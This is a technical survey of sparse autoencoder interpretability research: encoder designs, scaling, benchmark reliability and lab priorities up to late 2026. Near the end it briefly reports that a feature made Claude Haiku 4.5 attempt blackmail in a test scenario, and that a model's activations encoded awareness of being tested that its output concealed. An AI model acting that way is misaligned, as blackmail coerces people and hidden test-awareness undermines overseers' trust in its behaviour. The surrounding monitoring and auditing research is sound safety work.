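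Tanyel and Ayvaz explain such cases with a more general argument. If a vector is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. In the example, patching the remaining direction gives (1, −1), so the two effects on v are +1 and −1, which add up to zero. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole vector if the rest has an opposite effect on the output. They often found this in methods that train a direction to change the output as much as possible. In one small model, such a direction changed the output three times as much as the whole vector did. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. They also note that researchers disagree about whether a dormant pathway explains the original case.

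The patching test on Pythia is less exposed to this problem. The autoencoder learned its directions without any information about the model's output, and KL divergence penalises edits that make "Vanessa" more likely than it is in the target distribution. Some risk remains because ACDC chose features by their effect on the output, and the edited vectors combine coefficients from one text with reconstruction errors from another. Comparing each edited vector with the vectors that Pythia produces for ordinary text would be a useful check.

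### The same task with stricter tests

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where earlier research had identified the attention heads that perform the task. They described each text by three attributes: the name that should be the answer, the name that occurs twice, and which of the two comes first. For each value of an attribute, they averaged the activations over all texts with that value and subtracted the overall average. The resulting vectors form a dictionary built from labels, in which each activation has three active features. Replacing one feature changes one attribute, and in more than 80 percent of cases this produced the same prediction as fully replacing the relevant activations.

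This dictionary is a more demanding standard than PCA because it shows what good control of the task looks like. Makelov and colleagues compared it with sparse autoencoders trained on texts for this task and with others trained on general web text. To change an attribute, they removed up to a fixed number of features from the original activation and added features from the target, choosing those that brought the result closest to the target activation.

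Editing two to six features in the autoencoders trained on the task could change the order of the names, but had only limited success in changing the name that should be the answer. Autoencoders trained on general text often needed edits to 32 or more features for a noticeable effect, and some edits removed nearly everything the autoencoder had represented. The autoencoders trained on general text did about as well as those trained on the task with fixed random feature directions, which resembles the later result for soft-frozen decoders on causal editing.

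Cunningham and colleagues also trained their dictionaries on general text, so these results weaken the case that such dictionaries isolate the parts of this task. Makelov and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with PCA, so their results do not directly contradict it. They also edited the inputs and outputs of attention heads instead of the residual stream, and they say that more careful tuning could considerably improve their autoencoders.

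Cunningham et al. also tested the reconstruction errors separately. They replaced the activations with their reconstructions to see whether the reconstructions are sufficient. To test whether the reconstructions are necessary, they removed them and kept the error, adding back only the average activation. If the model still performs the task after this second edit, the error contains the information it needs. The autoencoders trained on general text did notably worse on these tests than those trained on the task, and both did worse than the dictionary built with labels.

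A dictionary can also miss information that the model uses. For example, one attention head represents both names, and removing either had about the same effect on the prediction, but autoencoders with a wide range of settings found many features for the correct name and few for the repeated name. The correct name's contribution to the activations was slightly larger. Makelov and colleagues artificially reduced it to test whether size was a cause, and they reproduced the same kind of failure in toy models. Because the training objective rewards reconstruction, a small difference in size can determine which of two equally important things gets its own features.

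In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether one can change a single step of a computation. When a model adds 17 and 25, it may represent the carried 1 from 7 + 5 separately from the digits. Replacing that representation with the corresponding one from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 42 to 32. This test is harder than the one with "Vanessa" because the edited model should give an answer that is right for neither input.

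An algorithm learned which units of each kind to copy. The table gives the percentage of cases with the expected answer, averaged over layers and sets of test inputs. The first two columns are for copying the answer letter in multiple-choice science questions.

| Units | Letter, Gemma-2-2B | Letter, Llama 3.1 8B | Carried 1, Gemma-2-2B | Carried 1, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of the residual stream | 82 | 85 | 33 | 47 |
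| PCA components | 78 | 84 | 32 | 37 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 70 | 74 | 32 | 38 |
| Directions trained for the task | 88 | 88 | 31 | 54 |

The sparse features did no better than PCA, apart from a one-point difference in one column, and no better than the plain coordinates, which Cunningham and colleagues had found no easier to interpret than random directions. However, the score does not depend on how many units the algorithm copies, so a method can succeed by copying hundreds of coordinates that each carry a little of the information. Cunningham and colleagues had counted the edits, and a sparse dictionary may still need fewer of them. *MIB* therefore does not contradict their result about compactness, but it also does not support the stronger idea that sparse features match the variables a model computes with.

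## Larger models, new training objectives and tests of usefulness since October 2023

In October 2023, a few weeks after Cunningham and colleagues released their paper, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported on the same method, which they had developed in parallel. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile. Little more than the final matrix comes after the MLP in such a model, so they could read almost directly from the weights which tokens a feature makes more likely. In Pythia, a feature's effect can pass through several more layers, so Cunningham and colleagues had to ablate features and rerun the model.

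| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-70M and 410M | One-layer transformer |
| Activations | Mainly the residual stream | MLP neurons |
| Training vectors | Usually 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Features per dimension | 0.5 to 8 | 1 to 256 |
| Encoder and decoder | One shared matrix | Separate matrices |
| Dead features | Restarts planned | Restarted during training |
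| Main evidence | Automatic scores against other directions, ablation, patching | Close study of single features, effects on logits |

Bricken and colleagues found that more training data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret. They periodically restarted dead features, meaning those that had not been active for many steps, by pointing their encoder weights at data that the dictionary reconstructed badly. They concentrated on one dictionary of 4,096 features and published the top examples and logit effects for every feature in 90 dictionaries. Cunningham and colleagues compared their features with more alternatives and worked on models with several layers, while Bricken and colleagues had far more data and could check a feature's description against its effects more directly.

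They also tried several classic dictionary learning methods before choosing the autoencoder, partly for reasons of scale and partly because they worried that iterative methods are "too strong" and might recover information from the activations that the network itself cannot access. An MLP, much like the encoder, does little more than multiply by a matrix and apply a nonlinear function, so on this view the encoder's weakness is an advantage. But this argument requires the encoder to fail on the same features as the network, and the errors that O'Neill and colleagues measured in single-pass encoders come from a limit on the encoder that does not depend on what the network can do.

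Another possibility was to train a model without superposition, which would not need a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues tried this, but even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic. They also looked for a single metric that would show whether an autoencoder was working, like the loss on new data in most machine learning, but found none satisfactory. Researchers therefore compared most later designs by how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features.

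### Encoders that do not shrink the coefficients

The L1 penalty lowers the coefficients of active features as well as switching others off. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the two jobs. Their encoder computes two numbers for feature j:

gⱼ = wⱼ·x + pⱼ and hⱼ = sⱼ(wⱼ·x) + qⱼ.

Each feature's coefficient is ReLU(hⱼ) if the gate gⱼ is positive and zero otherwise. Because gⱼ and hⱼ use the same direction wⱼ, the design adds only two parameters per feature. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of the gate, so hⱼ can take the right size without being penalized.

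An on-off gate has a slope of zero, so gradient descent cannot improve it through the reconstruction error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore added a second task, in which the positive gate values must also rebuild x through a frozen copy of the decoder. Each training step then takes up to 50 percent more compute, so they gave the ordinary autoencoders 50 percent more features to keep the comparison fair.

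Gated autoencoders needed about half as many active features as ordinary ones for a similar reconstruction, in tests on models of up to seven billion parameters. Rescaling an ordinary autoencoder's coefficients after training did not remove the whole difference, which suggests that the L1 penalty also affects the directions an autoencoder learns. In a small double-blind study, people found features from the two kinds of autoencoder similarly interpretable.

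With the shared direction, a gated encoder is equivalent to a simpler one that uses the JumpReLU function:

JumpReLU_θ(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise.

Here z is the encoder's value for a feature before the function is applied, and θ is a positive threshold learned for each feature. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained this version directly. They replaced the L1 penalty with λ times the number of active features, so each nonzero coefficient adds λ to the loss, whatever its size.

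Suppose a feature of length 1 overlaps with no other feature and its correct coefficient is z. Dropping the feature adds z² to the squared error and lowers the penalty by λ, so the best threshold is √λ. With λ = 1, a coefficient of 2 stays at 2, whereas the L1 penalty would reduce it to 1.5.

Counting active features makes θ hard to train, because a tiny change in θ usually leaves the loss on a given input unchanged. But the average loss over all inputs changes smoothly with θ. Raising θ switches a feature off on the inputs where z is just above the threshold, which increases the error on those inputs but lowers the penalty by λ for each one. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the net effect from the inputs in each batch whose z lies within a narrow window around θ, and adjust θ accordingly.

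The OpenAI researchers behind *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) instead revived the k-sparse autoencoder of Makhzani and Frey. Its encoder is

a = TopK(W(x − b)),

where TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. Training minimises only the squared error, so nothing shrinks the coefficients.

An example with three features shows how the designs differ. On one input, the features have encoder values of 3, 1.2 and 0.3, where the 0.3 is a false signal caused by overlap. On another, the values are 3, 2 and 1.2, and all three features are present.

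| Encoder | Coefficients on the first input | Coefficients on the second input |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3, 1.2, 0.3 | 3, 2, 1.2 |
| ReLU with 0.5 subtracted | 2.5, 0.7, 0 | 2.5, 1.5, 0.7 |
| JumpReLU with θ = 0.5 | 3, 1.2, 0 | 3, 2, 1.2 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 3, 1.2, 0 | 3, 2, 0 |

Subtracting a constant removes the false signal but makes all the other coefficients too small. JumpReLU and TopK avoid this shrinkage, but TopK drops a real feature from the second input because it allows the same number of features for every input.

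*Jumping Ahead* compared dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU reconstructed the activations better than gated encoders and at least as well as TopK. Randomly chosen features from all three designs received similar human ratings and similar automatic scores. JumpReLU and TopK produced more features active on over a tenth of all tokens than gated encoders did. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found these features harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06 percent of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 features.

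Another weakness of TopK appears when the wording of a text changes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. They trained dictionaries of three sizes on GPT-2 with three values of k. The results for rare features, those with an activation frequency between 0.5 and 5 percent, depended on k and hardly at all on the size of the dictionary:

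| k | Rare features still active after paraphrase | Inputs with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

When k is large, the last features selected score only slightly higher than the first ones rejected, so a small change in the activation vector can swap them. After a paraphrase, 94 percent of the active features nearest the cutoff were no longer active, compared with 0.6 percent of those furthest from it. Some of these losses are legitimate, since a feature for a particular word should switch off when the word disappears. Increasing k improved reconstruction but made the rare features less reliable, so a researcher who chose k by reconstruction error alone would miss the problem. Training the autoencoder to keep a text's features ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase raised the share that stayed active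 by 8.8 percentage points.

### Millions of features for GPT-4 and Claude

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, now including Hoagy Cunningham, applied an ordinary ReLU autoencoder to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They found the best-known dictionary feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Anthropic used it to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge whatever it was asked. This was an intervention on a model in everyday use, though one feature cannot show how the rest behave.

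Dead features were a serious problem at this size. According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, only 12 million of the 34 million features in one of these dictionaries were alive, meaning active at least once in 10 million tokens. In OpenAI's own tests, up to 90 percent of features died when the researchers did nothing to prevent it. They addressed this by starting each feature's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights, and by adding a loss that trained dead features to reconstruct whatever the live ones had missed.

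The OpenAI team used both remedies and TopK to train a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens, taken from a layer five sixths of the way through the model. Only 7 percent of the features were dead. The reconstruction error fell regularly enough as dictionaries grew that the researchers could predict it from dictionary size and k. Larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. The formula for predicting the error fit better when it included a term for error that no dictionary size would remove, which may mean that part of the activations is noise or has some other structure.

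A common measure of what the reconstructions lose is

loss recovered = 1 − (L_reconstruction − L_original)/(L_zero − L_original),

where L is the language model's loss with its activations reconstructed, unchanged or set to zero. For GPT-4 the result was 98.2 percent, which sounds nearly perfect. But setting the residual stream to zero wrecks the model, so even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. The OpenAI researchers therefore also asked how much training a complete language model would need to reach the same loss. The answer was 10 percent of the compute used to train GPT-4. The reconstructions therefore still lost information that the model uses, as they had in Pythia-70M, although the dictionary was thousands of times larger.

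A large enough dictionary can achieve low reconstruction error without revealing any structure in the activations, so the researchers also tested whether single features could classify texts on 61 tasks, such as recognising sentiment or language. For GPT-2, larger dictionaries generally did better, and their best features did much better than single coordinates of the residual stream.

They also warned that OpenAI's earlier method can give high scores to overly broad descriptions, and that this problem becomes more serious as dictionaries grow because the features become more specific.

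### Finding and controlling known concepts

If a dictionary separates a model's concepts, it should help a researcher detect one of them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. According to Peng and colleagues in *Position*, the study compared a classifier trained on Gemma-2-9B's activation vector for a text's last token with one trained on a sparse autoencoder's coefficients. The researchers repeated the comparison with few training examples, wrong labels, and far more examples of one answer than the other. The autoencoder did not help in any of these settings.

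Peng and colleagues point out that the coefficients cannot contain information about a text that the original activation vector lacks. A better arrangement of the same information can still help a classifier that has few examples to learn from. The tests with scarce and mislabelled data are therefore the most informative part of the study, because a dictionary of meaningful features should be most likely to help there.

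The features do contain much of the relevant information. Chanin ran a test based on the same 113 tasks, using a dictionary for the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Classifiers using a single well-chosen feature averaged 76 percent accuracy, and those using five averaged 80 percent. A person who wants to see what the classifier uses may still accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for a short list of features.

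Wu and colleagues, also in 2025, tested both detection and control for 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B. For detection, they generated texts with and without each concept. Four simpler methods, among them logistic regression on the activations and asking a language model, did better than the autoencoder. For control, they raised the feature that best predicted a concept and asked the model an ordinary question, for example where to go today when the concept was the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model then judged whether the answer was fluent, relevant and included the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better, as did finetuning the model on suitable answers. The bridge chatbot therefore demonstrated that a feature can have the expected effect, but raising the feature was not the best way to get that effect.

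### Finding concepts nobody specified

In all these tests the researcher names the concept beforehand. Peng and colleagues argue in *Position* that this is the wrong use for a dictionary, and that dictionaries are better at producing concepts nobody had named. Their first example is the work of Movva and colleagues, who used dictionaries to look for concepts that predict how many people click on a headline or which party a speaker in Congress belongs to. The features included "protests or actions of dissent" in headlines and criticism of inaction by Congress in speeches. Their second example is the work of Lindsey and colleagues, who used related methods to find which concepts a language model represents while it adds numbers, or after it has written the first line of a poem. A classifier cannot answer such questions, because someone has to choose its label first.

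The distinction explains the pattern of results well. It also lowers the standard a dictionary has to meet, because researchers can check a suggested concept with a classifier or an experiment, so a suggestion is useful even if the feature behind it is an imperfect detector. Checking does not help with concepts the dictionary misses, and no single dictionary gives a complete list, since training runs differ in many of their features. Peng and colleagues do not rule out using dictionaries for known concepts, and they cite newer studies with more favourable results, especially where cost matters.

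Finding the interesting features in a dictionary of tens of thousands is a separate task. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, had a language model describe 36,864 features of the small model SmolLM2 and arranged the descriptions on a zoomable map. They used it to find rare features, such as one for dashes and list markers within a larger group for punctuation. A wrong description puts a feature in the wrong place on the map.

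### How reliable the benchmarks are

Researchers who propose a new kind of autoencoder usually compare it with older ones on SAEBench, a collection of automatic tests. Chanin examined whether these tests can tell a better dictionary from a worse one. Two of the tests remove features and measure the effect on a classifier:

- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** follows the experiment by Marks and colleagues with professors and nurses. It removes the features most associated with the unwanted property and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears.
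- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains a classifier for each of several classes and removes the features that matter most to one of them. A good dictionary should damage that classifier and leave the others intact.

From repeated runs of each test on the same dictionary, Chanin first calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be chance:

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
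|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 features, a dictionary would have to score almost twice the average before one could trust the difference.

Chanin followed four autoencoders through training on 1.5 billion tokens. With 500 features removed, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on. The dictionaries may not have become worse, because on artificial data with known features, SCR scores were also lower for dictionaries closer to the true features when the test removed many features. Chanin advises against using either test.

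The remaining tests could distinguish very different autoencoders but not similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed. A researcher who runs such a test once and keeps the best variant may therefore be choosing by chance.

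The claims that gated, TopK and JumpReLU encoders reconstruct activations better rest on the measures that did best in this audit. There is much less evidence for ranking these encoders by how useful their features are. The comparisons with partly random autoencoders by Korznikov and colleagues give another reason not to infer usefulness from better reconstruction.

### Laboratories and their tools in late 2026

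Anthropic still uses dictionaries to investigate its models. The June 2026 issue of its *Circuits Updates* describes the usual procedure. Researchers find a transcript in which a model behaved in a worrying way, look for features active in it, and use those features to monitor other transcripts or to trace the computation. Such features include some for distress and for a model's awareness that it is being tested.

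The same report lists two practical problems. Even a short transcript gives thousands of coefficients, and many features concern grammar or particular words. One proposed remedy averages the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation and trains an autoencoder on the averages. If 50 features are active per token, a 300-token reply gives 15,000 coefficients with the usual method and 50 with this one. In a test on a Qwen model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to identify which of ten turns a set of features came from. Averaging lost some detail, and Claude succeeded 74 percent of the time with averaged features, compared with 95 percent with ordinary ones. But when asked which set described the whole turn better, it chose the averaged features 77 percent of the time.

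The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows why descriptions based on activating texts remain risky. It describes two features from a transcoder, which is related to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of later parts of the network instead of reconstructing its own input. Both features were active on the word "green" and promoted green-related tokens. Suppressing the first changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from "green" to "red". Suppressing the second had no effect on that answer, but it changed the model's answer to a question about the code for green in web pages.

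To test this more widely, Anthropic's researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one had an effect on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to have the effect. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only each feature's top examples. The score improved to 0.381 when it also saw which later features each one connects to, and to 0.355 when it saw the tokens each feature promotes as well. The researchers made the groups hard on purpose, but an auditor searching for a particular behaviour will often face such a choice. In one audit, several features seemed to represent desperation, but only one of them led Claude Haiku 4.5 to attempt blackmail in a test scenario when strengthened.

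Complete decomposition is no longer the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team, however. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it had moved toward work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words. Dictionaries can also help with this work, but they now have to compete with other tools.

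Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Peng and colleagues connect this decision to the poor results on detection and control. In December 2025, Smith and seven colleagues described a wider move in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could work on directly. Smith's co-authors included Rajamanoharan, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, who had developed the gated and JumpReLU designs.

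Some newer tools do not use a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Anthropic used this method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The descriptions are easier to read than a list of features, but training rewards only the reconstruction, so a fluent description can still be wrong. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods. Another such tool, Anthropic's Jacobian lens, uses the model's gradients to read out the concepts represented at a middle layer. The October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits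 Updates* (2026) describes an improved version that still needs only one matrix per layer.

Other researchers have gone back to studying neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, disputes the original reason for learning dictionaries. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 study of polysemantic neurons in an image classifier, and now attributes most of the confusion to flaws in that network and to weak tools. From preliminary audits of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. He adds that the figure depends on what counts as a single job and on how far one looks into weak activations.

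In November, Goodfire, the startup where he works, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which kept only the strongest 7.8 percent of neuron activations in the specialised parts of another Qwen model and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. Descriptions written by AI agents predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, when the alternative was random text. Unlike dictionary features, neurons leave no reconstruction error, because they are the network's own parts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in the work during talks about buying or working with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

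inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that the sparsity result came from one model and repeated the test on 23. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for the same small rise in loss fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold, so a person who wants to read them all has more work in a larger model.

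Neurons also have to pass the tests of usefulness that dictionaries struggled with. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that chosen neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *Part 1*, they write that few current interpretability tools use neurons and that most build on methods that include sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Academic work on dictionaries continues. In October 2026, Peng and colleagues cited the stability of many features across dictionary sizes as a reason to train still larger dictionaries.
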